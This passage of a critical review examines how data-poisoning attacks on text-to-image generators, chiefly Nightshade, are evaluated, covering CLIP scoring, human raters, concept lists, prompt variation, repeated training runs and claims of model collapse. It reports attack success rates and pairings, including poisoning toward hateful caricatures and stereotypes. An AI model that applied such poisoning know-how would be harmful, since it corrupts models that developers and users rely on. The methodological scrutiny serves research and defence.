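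The objection is sound in principle, and the DALL·E-m result supports it. A second classifier doesn't solve the problem, since it also predicts only the genre. Both classifiers would accept a generic impressionist landscape as an imitation of Monet. But the reply by Shan and colleagues supports its case with example pictures for four artists, two living and two historical, and gives no success rates, so it shows that IMPRESS can leave visible damage but not how often.

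The choice of metric doesn't explain all of the disagreement. *Glaze* reports a genre shift of 96.0% for historical artists, meaning that CLIP assigned the right genre to only about 4% of the imitations. The IMPRESS evaluation used nearly the same measure and found 42.5% before any attempt to remove the protection. Both evaluations used CLIP, so the gap must come from other differences, such as the IMPRESS group's use of its own version of Glaze, written from the paper, and a different set of paintings.

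Nightshade used CLIP as its main measure of success, yet it became public in the same month that its developers stopped using CLIP to measure style imitation. These decisions can be reconciled, because ignoring image quality biases the two measurements in opposite directions. An attempt to remove a protection fails if the resulting pictures are poor, so CLIP, which is insensitive to quality, makes the removal look more successful than it is. Nightshade tries to spoil a model's response to a word such as "dog", so poor pictures count as success and CLIP makes the attack look weaker. CLIP's insensitivity to quality therefore doesn't inflate Nightshade's claim to disrupt a word, but it also doesn't support the stronger claim that the attacker controls what appears instead.

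Hönig and colleagues responded to the dispute by using only human comparisons. They showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, two imitations of the same artist. One came from a model trained on protected art, usually after an attempt to remove the protection, and the other from a model trained on unprotected art. One study asked which picture looked better. Another asked which captured the artist's style better, regardless of flaws in quality. For each artist, they used ten prompts and five raters per comparison:

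$$\text{success rate}=\frac{1}{10\cdot 5}\sum_{\text{prompts}}\sum_{\text{raters}}\mathbb{1}\left[\text{imitation from protected art preferred}\right]$$

A rate near 50% again means the protection had no measurable effect, and a rate near zero means it worked. Hönig and colleagues found that raters' answers about quality and style were very similar, and averaged them in their main results. Asking about quality as well as style directly addresses the Glaze team's complaint, because raters could penalise a spoiled picture even if its style was right.

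Noisy upscaling, the most effective removal method, achieved a success rate of 42.2% for historical artists and 43.5% for contemporary ones. The Glaze team had objected that IMPRESS worked poorly on artists whose styles the base model hadn't already learned. These similar rates are good evidence that noisy upscaling doesn't share that limitation.

With 50 judgements per question, the rate for a single artist has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The averages over ten artists are more precise and suggest that a little of the protection remained. Hönig and colleagues also report a "best-of-4" rate, which uses the method that human raters judged most successful for each picture. That rate exceeded 50%, but it compares the best of four attempts with a single attempt. It shows what a persistent imitator could achieve, and is less useful as a measure of any one method.

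A preference also doesn't show that either picture is good. Hönig and colleagues found that neither picture matched the artist's style well in many of the cases where all five raters preferred the imitation from unprotected art. They had checked separately that their method could imitate unprotected art.

The two groups disagree about who should judge the imitations. In its reply to IMPRESS, the Glaze team argues that ordinary users of Mechanical Turk or Prolific often lack the expertise to recognise a successful imitation, and that professional artists can be too expensive. Hönig and colleagues answer that ordinary people are potential buyers of digital art, so imitations that convince them could reduce an artist's sales. They wanted to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses.

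Both positions are reasonable, because an artist can judge fidelity to a style and a buyer can judge whether the imitation would compete with the original. The Glaze team's argument raises the question of whether Nightshade's human raters, who also came from Prolific, could judge art styles reliably. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a dog, but far fewer people know what late Renaissance Mannerism looks like, and art styles make up a quarter of Nightshade's concepts.

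### Newer metrics and human judgement

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly replaced CLIP with models that can answer questions about a picture. *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes VQAScore as the probability that such a model answers "Yes" when asked whether the picture matches the text. Other evaluations give a multimodal judge (a general language model that accepts images) written instructions for scoring the pictures.

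CLIP agrees poorly with human raters on difficult prompts. *CulturalFrames* (2025) tested six automatic metrics on images meant to meet the expectations of a particular culture. CLIPScore consistently did worse than the others, and every metric correlated poorly with human ratings of image quality. The human raters also disagreed with one another, with a correlation of only 0.38, but even the best metric's correlation with their ratings was lower than that.

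*KnowVis* (2026) tested pictures that require factual knowledge, and compared CLIPScore and VQAScore with human answers to specific questions about each picture. Across three fields of knowledge, the correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22 for CLIPScore and from 0.03 to 0.25 for VQAScore. In formal science, people tended to judge pictures with higher CLIPScores as slightly worse. A question-answering metric such as VQAScore is therefore not necessarily a large improvement over CLIPScore.

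Multimodal judges have done better in some tests. *GenExam* (2025) gives image generators exam questions from several school and university subjects. Five experts scored 250 pictures, and the judge's scores agreed strongly with theirs. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) examines whether figures of speech in a prompt intrude on the picture. Its judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.939 with the average ratings of 12 people, though on only 30 pictures.

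The same study measured how much a rating depends on the person who gives it. The reliability of a single rater was 0.784, where 1 is perfect, while the reliability of the average rating from all 12 raters was 0.978. In a study like Nightshade, errors by individual raters partly cancel in the overall success rate, so rater reliability matters more when deciding whether a particular picture is a failure. Checking CLIP's labels picture by picture would therefore require several raters for each picture.

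Agreement between two automatic judges cannot replace this check. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) scored 46 pairs of images with GPT-4o and Gemini. The two models' scores correlated at 0.58 to 0.63, depending on the quality measured, and the comparison with human experts was still unfinished. Even if the models agreed perfectly, they could both be making the same mistakes.

None of this shows that CLIP failed at Nightshade's much easier task. The classifier correctly labelled more than 92% of the pictures from each clean model, a figure lowered by the generator's errors as well as its own. So CLIP can recognise ordinary pictures of the listed objects and styles. Its performance on distorted pictures from a partly poisoned model is less certain, and the recent validation studies used ordinary generators.

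Speed is one reason to keep using CLIP. According to *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), CLIPScore took about 5.4 minutes to score 1,800 text-image pairs, while GPT-5 as a judge took 329 minutes. Nightshade's main test used 1,000 generated pictures for each of 121 concepts, or 121,000 for one model at one dose. At those speeds, CLIP would need about six hours to score them and GPT-5 about 15 days. A sensible compromise would be to score every picture with CLIP and a random sample of 2,000 with GPT-5, which would add about six hours. GPT-5 could also be allowed to answer "unrecognisable", an option Nightshade's classifier lacked.

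Measures of quality alone have the opposite weakness from CLIP because they ignore the prompt. In *EMoE*, the generator followed Finnish prompts badly. Its pictures averaged 5.9 out of 10 for visual appeal but −2.1 on ImageReward, which also considers the prompt. A poisoned model that draws beautiful cats for "dog" would show the same pattern. A study therefore needs separate scores for the picture's quality and its content.

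CLIP scores can also rise when a model changes in ways an attacker might want. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) found that pictures of male medical professionals scored 0.02 higher than pictures of female ones for the prompt "doctor", and 0.061 lower for "nurse". A model that drew only male doctors and only female nurses would score more than 5% higher on alignment than a balanced model. Poisoning a generator to draw these stereotypes more often would therefore raise its alignment score.

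### When the generator also uses CLIP

Stable Diffusion encodes prompts with CLIP's text encoder, so scoring its images with CLIP could hide errors. If the encoder gives two different prompts nearly the same vector, the images can't reflect the difference between the prompts, and a score computed with the same encoder won't reveal the error.

Researchers have raised this concern more often than they have measured it. *On the Difference of BERT-style and CLIP-style Text Encoders* (2023) asks whether pictures made with CLIP's text vectors get higher CLIP scores just because the same model is used for both. It argues that its own experiment keeps the two uses separate, but doesn't measure the size of the effect. In a related situation, *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (2026) takes the precaution of preparing its training data with one version of CLIP and scoring the results with a larger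 version. The two versions may still share some errors because they come from the same family.

Replacing CLIP score with another metric doesn't necessarily remove the overlap between the metric and the image generator. Stable Diffusion 2 uses the text encoder from a version of CLIP called ViT-H/14, and *Prototypicality Bias* lists the same version as the basis of PickScore and HPSv2, two metrics designed to predict human preferences. VQAScore also uses a model with a CLIP component.

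CLIP seems unlikely to bias Nightshade's results much. The poison changes the denoiser but not the text encoder, and any version of CLIP can distinguish a dog from a cat. The clean and poisoned models also share a text encoder, so comparing them should cancel much of any bias. DeepFloyd provides a rough check because it encodes prompts with T5, a language model trained only on text. With 200 poison samples made for each model, DeepFloyd failed 90% of the time as measured by CLIP, close to the 87% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 91% for SDXL.

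The human ratings are a better check, because people don't share an encoder with any of the models. Two of the checkpoints use CLIP's text encoder. If that overlap made CLIP too lenient, human raters should have reported clearly more failures than CLIP did for the checkpoints. Shan and colleagues give both figures in the text for only one dose, 750 mismatched samples, and there was no gap between them.

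## Choice of concepts, test prompts and repeated runs

Every success rate in these studies is an average over a particular set of words, prompts and trained models. The choice of words alone can change the rate by tens of percentage points, even with the same attack and scoring.

### The list of 121 concepts

Shan and colleagues followed earlier research on popular prompts when choosing their target concepts. They describe the concepts as 91 common objects from MSCOCO, 20 historical art styles from WikiArt (a collection of labelled paintings) and 10 digital styles such as anime. The list in their appendix instead has 93 objects, 27 WikiArt styles and no digital styles. Some of the objects, including "lawyer", "astronaut" and "pyramid", aren't MSCOCO categories. Another test in that appendix covers 28 WikiArt styles.

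Two extra objects would barely change an average. The styles matter more, because anyone repeating the experiment has to guess which 20 of the 27 to use, and many of them overlap. The 27 include "Cubism", "Analytical Cubism" and "Synthetic Cubism"; "Realism", "New Realism" and "Contemporary Realism"; four styles with "Renaissance" in the name; and "Impressionism" and "Post Impressionism". Removing any seven styles would still leave some of these overlaps. Shan and colleagues call the concepts "all mutually semantically distinct", but styles such as Cubism and Analytical Cubism are not.

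The overlaps matter because CLIP assigns each image only one label. If a clean model generates an obviously cubist portrait and CLIP scores it slightly higher for "Analytical Cubism" than for "Cubism", the picture counts as a failure. Clean models fail less than 8% of the time, so such errors must be uncommon overall, but they could still be frequent in a few styles. A dozen styles could fail half the time without any poison if the other 109 concepts failed only 3% of the time.

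Poisoning can make the problem worse. A cubist picture needs to change only slightly before CLIP assigns it a neighbouring label, whereas a picture of a dog has to change a great deal before CLIP labels it a toaster. The same mild damage could therefore produce a higher success rate for a style than for an object. Accepting any of the three cubist labels for "Cubism" would fix most of this, as would reporting each concept's failure rate next to its rate in the clean model.

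The destination concept can cause a similar problem. Shan and colleagues picked it at random from the same category, so "desk" might be paired with "table", or "Cubism" with "Analytical Cubism". An attack that replaced desks with tables would score close to 100%, but few users would notice. Probably only a handful of the 121 pairs are this close.

### Styles, rare words and the attacker's goal

Mismatched captions corrupted styles more effectively than objects, both in the model trained from scratch and in the checkpoints. Shan and colleagues suggest this is because a style affects the whole picture, while an object occupies only part of it. That is plausible, but the overlapping labels would produce the same pattern, and a difference in frequency would too, if names such as "Fauvism" are rarer in captions than words such as "car". Comparing styles and objects of equal frequency, with human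 raters as well as CLIP, would help separate the three explanations.

Shan and colleagues tested 15 objects that ranged from rare to common in the training data, and the attack worked better on the rarer ones. They measured rarity by word frequency, which is the share of captions that contain the word, and by semantic frequency, which also counts captions with related words. A word counted as related if its CLIP text vector was within a distance of 4.8 from the target's. Success correlated only weakly with word frequency but strongly with semantic frequency.

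The two measures can differ greatly. In LAION-Aesthetic, "neon" and "anime" are about equally common, appearing in 0.024% and 0.027% of captions. With related words included, the figures are 0.93% for "neon" and 0.036% for "anime". If the finding holds for these words, "anime" should be much easier to corrupt.

Fifteen concepts are enough to suggest the direction of the relationship but not to measure its strength. An observed correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. All 15 concepts were objects, so the test can't show whether rare styles are easier to corrupt than common ones.

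Words that people commonly use in prompts may be harder to poison than the 121 concepts in the experiment. Shan and colleagues give semantic frequencies for ten of the most common words in Midjourney prompts. These average 0.83%, about five times the 0.16% average for the target concepts. "Portrait" reaches 3.28%, or nearly 20 million pairs in LAION-Aesthetic. The sample is small, and four of the ten words fall below the target concepts' average. But an attacker who wants to affect many users would choose popular words, and some of those are associated with far more clean data than the words in the experiment.

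Other studies show that results depend heavily on the pairing of target and destination. Wu and colleagues poisoned Stable Diffusion 2 with five images of the meme Pepe the Frog. The generated pictures were on average 49% similar to the meme when the target was "dog" and 85% similar when it was "cartoon frog". Some of that gap probably existed before the attack, since an ordinary cartoon frog looks more like Pepe than a dog does. Results also varied by destination for the same target. With "cat" as the target, five images produced 77% similarity to the antisemitic caricature but only 53% to Pepe. Five poison images are therefore enough only for certain pairs.

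Duan and colleagues ran their own version of Nightshade as a baseline on six goals, each tying an unrequested feature to an ordinary word. They measured the share of pictures that contained the feature.

| Word in the prompt | Feature the attacker wants | Nightshade on SDXL | Nightshade on Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accident | Blood | 43.75% | 84.38% |
| Attractive lady | Black skin | 45.31% | 92.06% |
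| CEO | Bald head | 75.00% | 67.19% |
| Fruit | Strawberry | 90.62% | 93.75% |
| Cat | Anime style | 50.00% | 52.34% |
| Old | Eyeglasses | 89.06% | 62.50% |

A study that tested only fruit would have reported a success rate of over 90% on both models, and one that tested only cats about 50%. The goals also rank differently on the two models, so a concept that is easy to attack in SDXL isn't necessarily easy to attack elsewhere. These goals differ from Nightshade's original one, so the table isn't a replication of the original rates.

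### From "a photo of a dog" to longer prompts

In their main tests, Shan and colleagues used one prompt for all 1,000 images of a concept, either "a photo of" the object or "a painting in" the style. Because real prompts are more varied, the team also tested four other kinds of prompt on SDXL poisoned with 200 samples per concept. They wrote more than 300 prompts for each concept and generated five images from each prompt.

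| Kind of prompt | Example | Prompts per concept | Attack success rate (CLIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | A photo of a dog | 1 | 91% |
| New setting | A dog in Amazon rainforest | 20 | 90% |
| New viewpoint | Back view of a dog | 4 | 91% |
| Artist's style | A dog in style of Van Gogh | 195 | 90% |
| Changed property | A blue dog | 100 | 89% |

This is good evidence that the attack doesn't depend on the exact words "a photo of", but weaker evidence that wording makes no difference, because 200 samples is a high dose. A difference between kinds of prompt would be easier to see at a dose that corrupts half the pictures. The paper also doesn't give the clean model's failure rate for these prompts, and a clean model may well fail more often on "a blue dog" than on "a photo of a dog".

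The attack succeeded somewhat less often on the longest prompts, though still over 80% of the time. Shan and colleagues took 20 prompts of more than 30 words from Midjourney's showcase website and replaced the original subject with a poisoned concept. One begins "front view of a hyper realistic", followed by the concept and details such as a "white and blue body". The drop of up to ten points could mean that the extra words dilute the effect of the poisoned one, but 20 prompts are too few to be sure.

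In the examples that Shan and colleagues give for both tests, the poisoned concept is the main subject of the picture. They also claim that a model poisoned for "dog" will draw cats for prompts such as "a large dog driving a car". CLIP is badly suited to testing this claim because it must choose one label from a list that includes "car", and it might choose "car" even if the dog were drawn perfectly. The problem is greater when the concept is incidental, as in "a crowded beach at sunset with a dog in the distance". CLIP might label a clean model's picture "person", which would count as a successful attack. A study of such prompts would need a judge that can answer a direct question, such as whether the picture contains a dog.

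When Duan and colleagues tested their own attack, some of their prompts asked for distant figures or people seen from behind, so the judges couldn't tell whether someone was wearing glasses. They give this as one reason the measured success rate never reached 100%.

### Captions that resemble the test prompt

The default prompt may favour the attack because it resembles the poison captions. Shan and colleagues choose these captions by their similarity to the bare concept word. The top-ranked captions are likely to be short phrases about a dog and little else, much like "a photo of a dog", whereas clean captions mention dogs in many contexts. The default test therefore measures the attack on the kind of text the poisoned model has most strongly learned to associate with cats.

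The results for varied prompts suggest that this advantage is small at 200 samples, since the success rate fell by no more than two points. It could be larger at 25 or 50 samples, because the model has had fewer chances to learn the word's new meaning in every context.

A further experiment shows that the choice of captions affects which prompts fail. Shan and colleagues normally require every poison caption to contain the target word. In a broader version of the attack, they dropped this requirement and took the 5,000 captions closest to the target from all of LAION-5B, so some captions mentioned only related concepts. They measured how often SDXL failed on other words, grouped by how far each word's text vector was from the target's.

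| Distance from the target word | Average number of concepts | Standard captions | Broader captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target itself) | 1 | 96% | 94% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 94% | 93% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 79% | 90% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 36% | 41% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% |

These rates are for 200 poison samples. With broader captions, words at a moderate distance from the target failed 11 points more often, while the target word failed two points less often. The broader attack would therefore have ranked slightly worse in a test of the target word alone, but better in a test with a wider vocabulary.

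The same distances give a rough idea of what might happen when software rewrites a prompt. Some image services use a language model to expand short requests, so "a dog" might become "a golden retriever running through a sunlit meadow". If the new phrase is close to "dog" in the text encoder, the attack should usually still work. If it is further away, the failure rate could fall to around 36%. Added detail might lower it too, judging by the long Midjourney prompts. Shan and colleagues considered a trainer who replaces a poisoned word with a synonym, but didn't test a system that rewrites whole prompts.

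The reported prompts are all in English. Whether "perro" or "chien" would also produce a cat probably depends on how close the text encoder places those words to "dog". A test would need a baseline from an unpoisoned model in each language, because a model that already follows Spanish prompts poorly would seem poisoned even if it weren't.

### Test prompts in related attacks

Wu and colleagues captioned every poison image "a photo of a cat" and, in their main test, generated 100 images from that same prompt. This is the easiest possible test of an association between a sentence and a picture. Changing the wording hardly changed the effect. Average similarity to the caricature was 80.9% for "a photo of a cat", 80.5% for "an image of a cat" and 82.1% for "a picture of a cat". In the attack with Pepe, adding an adjective to "cartoon frog" also changed the similarity by less than two points.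 They tested only prompts with a single concept and left prompts with several concepts for future work.

The object backdoor of Zhai and colleagues has to work in fuller sentences, such as "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella", with the trigger placed in front. A successful attack replaces the dog with a cat but otherwise follows the prompt. This is harder than just producing a cat, so their lower success rates are difficult to compare with Nightshade's.

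Duan and colleagues took the most care to separate training from testing. Four language models wrote the prompts for the poison, and two others, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the test prompts, so the attack had to work on sentences it hadn't been built around. Different language models may still describe "an old man" in similar ways, and the test prompts may not resemble those of real users, who often write in fragments. Some of the study's plots of success during training use the training prompts, so they aren't comparable with the final results.

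### Why 1,000 images are not 1,000 trials

If an attack succeeds in 91% of 1,000 images from one poisoned model, the margin of error is less than two percentage points. This margin covers only the randomness of image generation. All 1,000 images come from the same weights, which depend on the poison samples the attacker happened to make, the clean pairs in the data set and the order in which training used the samples. A second training run would change all of these, and the new model might fail more or less often.

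Suppose that researchers train *k* models with the same attack and generate *m* images from each. The true failure rate varies between models with variance σ², around an average of *p*. The standard error (SE) of the measured average is then given by

$$\text{SE}^2=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)-\sigma^2}{k\,m}$$

More images shrink only the second term. With a single model, *k* is 1, so the first term stays at σ² however many images the model generates. We also can't estimate σ² from one model, because there is no other model to compare it with.

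In an invented example, a team trains five models with the same attack, generates 1,000 images from each and finds failure rates of 62%, 71%, 80%, 86% and 91%. The average is 78%. If the team treats all 5,000 images as independent, the 95% confidence interval is 77 to 79%. If it treats the five training runs as the sample, the interval is 64 to 92%. The 5,000 images provide about as much information about the attack as 63 independent ones would. If the team had trained only the last model, it would have reported 91%, with an interval of 89 to 93%, which excludes the five-model average.

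Variation between concepts has the same effect. Across the six goals tested by Duan and colleagues, their version of Nightshade succeeded against SDXL 65.6% of the time on average. They report using 256 images for one entry in the same table. If every goal used that many, the margin of error over images would be about two points. If the six goals are a sample from a wider population of possible goals, the margin is about 23 points. The average for Stable Diffusion 3.5 is 75.4%, but with margins this wide, six goals can't show which model is easier to attack.

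Comparisons between attacks are uncertain for the same reason. Duan and colleagues report that BadReward beat the stronger of two baselines in 7 of 12 settings and tied in one. If the two attacks were equally good, BadReward would still win at least 7 of the 11 untied settings about 27% of the time by chance. Their headline success rate of "up to 96.88%" comes from the best of 24 combinations of goal, model and training method, so it's a poor guide to what a new attack would achieve.

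Nightshade's averages are more reliable because they cover 121 concepts. If Shan and colleagues trained a separate model for each concept, the averages include variation between runs as well as between concepts. Even if individual results typically varied by 15 points, the margin of error on the average would be only about three points. Claims about a single concept have much less support. The paper's introduction, for example, describes a model that draws a cow "for every mention of a car" after 50 samples, although attacks with that many samples succeeded only 70 to 80% of the time on average. The correlation between rarity and success also relies on individual results for 15 objects, so an unusual run could shift it noticeably.

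### Which studies repeat their training

Researchers in this field rarely repeat their experiments. The text of the Nightshade paper reports no repeated training of the same attack and no confidence intervals. It does report ten repetitions of a word-frequency comparison, but these required only new samples of captions. Duan and colleagues report no repeated runs or intervals for attack success in their main text, although they do report how much annotators differed in a separate study of the poison images.

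Wu and colleagues repeated some of their experiments. When they tested whether one clean picture of a dog could protect the word "dog", they averaged five runs, each with a randomly chosen picture. This was useful because a single picture might have been unusually effective. They also averaged five runs when measuring the similarity between two concepts in the clean model, but that test involved no poisoning. For the main attack, they describe one poisoned model per setting.

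Research on other kinds of model sets a higher standard for repetition. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials of each attack on image classifiers, and Carlini and Terzis trained eight CLIP models per setting. Small add-ons make repetition practical for image generators too. Chen and colleagues used hundreds of LoRA add-ons and more than 200,000 images, although these covered many scenarios and base models.

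Training from scratch costs more, but repeating only some of the 121 attacks would still be a useful check. At the earlier estimate of $770 per run, training three models for each of ten randomly chosen concepts would cost about $23,000. The three models for a concept should differ in their poison samples, clean data and training order. The spread among each concept's three models would give a direct estimate of σ², which could supply error bars for the concepts trained only once.

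## Claims that many poisons break the whole model

Nightshade claims in its abstract that "a moderate number" of attacks on different words can disable a model for "any and all prompts". A few attacks can coexist in one model. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "dog" to produce cats and "fantasy art" to produce impressionism, with 100 samples each, a prompt containing both terms produced a cat in a roughly impressionist style. With hundreds of attacks, the model also failed to produce coherent images for words that nobody had targeted, but by then poison made up a large part of the training data.

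### The results and their poison shares

Shan and colleagues picked nouns at random from the training data, made 100 poison samples for each, and trained a single model on all of them. They generated 20,000 images from MSCOCO captions and measured the CLIP alignment score, where higher is better, and FID, where lower is better. The poison shares in the table are calculated from the size of each run. For SDXL, the lower share is based on the main text's figure of 100,000 clean pairs, and the higher share is based on the appendix's figure of 50,000.

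| Model | Poisoned concepts | Poison share of all data | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL, continued training | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| | 100 | 9% or 17% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| | 250 | 20% or 33% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| | 500 | 33% or 50% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| From scratch | 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| | 100 | 1% | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| | 250 | 2.4% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| | 500 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| | 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.22 | 44.2 |

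With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL scored worse on both measures than AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017. Shan and colleagues also show pictures for the untargeted prompts "a person", "a painting" and "seashell". The pictures were noticeably worse at 250 concepts and looked like random noise at 500 to 1,000.

"Moderate" fairly describes the number of words attacked, since 250 is about 1% of the 22,833 distinct words in LAION-Aesthetic's captions, but not the amount of poison. The 250 attacks on SDXL added 25,000 poison samples, a fifth to a third of everything the model trained on during the update. Shan and colleagues open their paper by contrasting Nightshade with older attacks on classifiers, which need poison approaching 20% of the training set, but breaking the whole of SDXL took at least that share.

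The from-scratch result is more impressive, because poison making up 4.8% of the training data lowered the alignment score to 0.24. But keeping the same ratio of poison to clean data in a set with 600 million clean pairs would take 30 million poison samples. Shan and colleagues call poisoning even 1% of such a data set unrealistic for an attacker without special resources. They report 250,000 downloads of the Nightshade app in its first five days. If everyone who downloaded it had added one poisoned image to a data set of that size, poison would have made up about 0.04% of the data.

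### Spillover from neighbouring words

Some untargeted prompts fail because poison for one word also affects related words. When Shan and colleagues aimed 100 samples at a single concept in SDXL, words within a distance of 6 from it in the text encoder's space failed about 71% of the time. On average, 18 of the 2,000 words they tested (0.9%) were that close to the poisoned one. If the 250 concepts were a similar mix of words, the average word in the vocabulary would have about two of them within that distance. Many untargeted prompts should therefore fail even if the attacks don't interact. Poison can also affect related prompts that can't be identified by this distance. After 100 poison samples for an art style, prompts that named only an artist who worked in that style failed 77 to 81% of the time.

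Spillover can't easily explain pictures that look like noise, though. A model poisoned to draw cats for "dog" also draws a cat for "puppy", which is wrong but recognisable. The noise must have another cause, such as poisoning several similar words toward unrelated concepts, or damage from the training itself.

### The score for random noise

Shan and colleagues describe the SDXL model with 250 poisoned concepts as close to one that outputs random noise. They give the noise model an alignment score of 0.20 and an FID of 49.4. On either measure, the model with 250 poisoned concepts is about 70% of the way from the clean model to the noise model, and the one with 500 is more than 90% of the way.

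An FID of 49.4 looks too low for noise. The network that FID relies on should turn different pictures of pure noise into nearly the same vector. The generated set would then have almost no variance, and the FID formula would reduce to

$$\text{FID}_{\text{noise}}\approx\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$$

The last term is the total variance of the vectors for the real photographs. It doesn't depend on any generator, so anyone could calculate it from MSCOCO. If it exceeds 49.4, the published figure can't be a standard FID for Gaussian noise.

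A later experiment gives another reason for doubt. *Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested EvilEdit, which plants backdoors by editing a model's weights directly. After edits for 500 pairs of concepts, the model had an FID of 80.9, but human raters still judged 22.4% of its pictures for ordinary prompts correct. The study's clean model had an FID of 18.7, not far from the 15.0 for clean SDXL. It would be strange for a model that still draws some things correctly to score so much worse than noise.

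Shan and colleagues may have decoded random latents, which would look more like a picture than random pixels do, or used a different feature network. The paper has too little detail to tell. If noise really scored 300, for example, the model with 250 poisoned concepts would be less than a tenth of the way from the clean model's score to the noise score. The alignment scores don't depend on the noise score, and they still show severe damage.

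### Collapse as a matching problem

*Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation for the collapse. Four of the paper's five authors also worked on Nightshade, so it isn't an independent replication.

They treat a generator's training as an attempt to match two maps, one of captions and one of images, on which similar items lie close together. The training pairs tell the model which point on one map belongs to which point on the other. For *N* pairs of an image *x* and a caption *y*, they define the alignment difficulty as

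$$\text{AD}=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i D(x_i,y_i)+\frac{1-\alpha}{N^2}\sum_{i,k}\left|D_{\text{img}}(x_i,x_k)-D_{\text{txt}}(y_i,y_k)\right|$$

Each *D* is a distance between CLIP vectors, scaled from 0 to 1, and α is 0.8. The first term is the average mismatch between an image and its own caption. The second compares every pair of samples and grows when similar captions belong to dissimilar images or the reverse.

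Poisoning one word hardly changes alignment difficulty (AD), so the model can learn "dog means cat" about as easily as it learned the correct meaning. Ding and colleagues argue that with many poisoned words, the data contains more contradictions than the model can learn, so the model produces unrecognizable averages of incompatible pictures. They prove for a simplified case that AD can rise with the number of poisoned concepts, but the claim that a high enough AD makes a model collapse is a conjecture.

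The main experiments trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on sets of 50,000 image-caption pairs, with 40 poison samples per concept replacing clean pairs. Each resulting model then generated five images for each of 1,000 common nouns. An image counted as accurate if its CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeded 0.236, and as usable if it also passed an automatic test of visual appeal.

| Kind of poison | Poisoned concepts | Poison share | AD | Accurate images, untargeted words | Usable images, all words |
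|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| Mismatched captions | 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 65.6% | 57.6% |
| | 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 43.5% | 41.6% |
| | 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 34.0% | 35.6% |
| Perturbed | 100 | 8% | 0.446 | 71.7% | 66.3% |
| | 250 | 20% | 0.453 | 62.5% | 55.2% |
| | 500 | 40% | 0.465 | 54.8% | 47.3% |

These results confirm that the damage reaches untargeted words, though some of those words were similar in meaning to poisoned ones. About a fifth of the 500 nouns that were never poisoned had a synonym among the nouns eligible for poisoning. The results don't support the claim that the model stops working for all prompts, since nearly half the images were usable after 500 attacks with perturbed poison.

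These results are also weaker evidence for the theory than the strong correlation between AD and damage suggests. With mismatched captions, AD rose by 0.029, 0.074 and 0.151 as the poison share rose to 8%, 20% and 40%, almost exactly in proportion. Any theory in which more poison does more harm would therefore fit the data equally well. The same AD also doesn't always mean the same damage. Poisoning 100 concepts with mismatched captions and 500 with perturbed poison produced nearly equal AD, at 0.470 and 0.465, but the share of accurate images differed by 11 points. One likely reason is that Ding and colleagues calculate AD with CLIP, which barely registers Nightshade's perturbations.

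Poisoning less common nouns, ranked 1,501 to 2,000 by frequency, left 39.2% of images for a set of untargeted words usable, compared with 37.5% after poisoning the top 500. Rarer words are individually easier to corrupt, but poisoning them did about as much damage to the model as a whole as poisoning common ones.

The damage differed for other starting models. With 100 poisoned concepts, the share of usable images fell from 87.7% to 49.5% for SDXL and from 89.1% to 18.1% for Stable Diffusion 2.1. Many of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 images were a single block of colour, yet 85.4% of its images passed the CLIP threshold. A latent diffusion model trained from scratch on 150,000 pairs was damaged less. With 500 poisoned concepts, its usable share fell from 72.8% to 47.8%, about two thirds of the original level. Ding and colleagues imply two different poison counts for these runs, 40 and 120 per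 concept. The AD values match those in the table, so the count was probably 120, with the same 40% share.

### Missing controls

To attribute the collapse to the poison, we need to know what the same training does without poisoned data. Shan and colleagues don't say whether their clean SDXL model went through the same training as the poisoned ones or was used as its developers released it.

Ding and colleagues report a model trained further on clean data, but its 90% accuracy is hard to interpret. They set the CLIP threshold at the 10th percentile of scores from a clean Stable Diffusion 1.5, so a clean model scores 90% almost by definition. They state a learning rate, 0.00004, only for the poisoned models. They attribute this rate to Nightshade, whose paper doesn't mention one, and it is four times the rate Wu and colleagues used for their hateful-meme attack. If the clean model was trained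 at a lower rate, some of the difference between it and the poisoned models comes from the learning rate.

Three of their results suggest that the training settings may have done some of the damage:

- When they poisoned a single concept, with poison at 1% of the data, accuracy for 500 other words was 83.2%, about seven points below the clean model. One poisoned word should hardly affect 500 others.
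- SDXL's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 56.4% with the first 100 concepts, but only to 47.3% with 500. Most of the loss came with the smallest dose, as it would if all the poisoned runs shared some other cause of damage.
- With 100 concepts and perturbed poison, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the poisoned words accurately 81% of the time and the untargeted ones only 71.7% of the time. The poison had barely worked on its own targets, yet the rest of the vocabulary had suffered more.

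None of these is conclusive. The poisoned words came from the most common nouns, for example, which may be easier to draw.

Neither team reports a run with randomly shuffled captions. In the largest runs by Ding and colleagues, 40% of the training pairs were poison with randomly chosen destinations, which is close to shuffling 40% of the captions. If shuffled captions did the same harm, the collapse would be an ordinary effect of bad data and wouldn't require an attack. The teams also don't hold the amount of poison fixed while changing the number of concepts, so we can't separate their effects.

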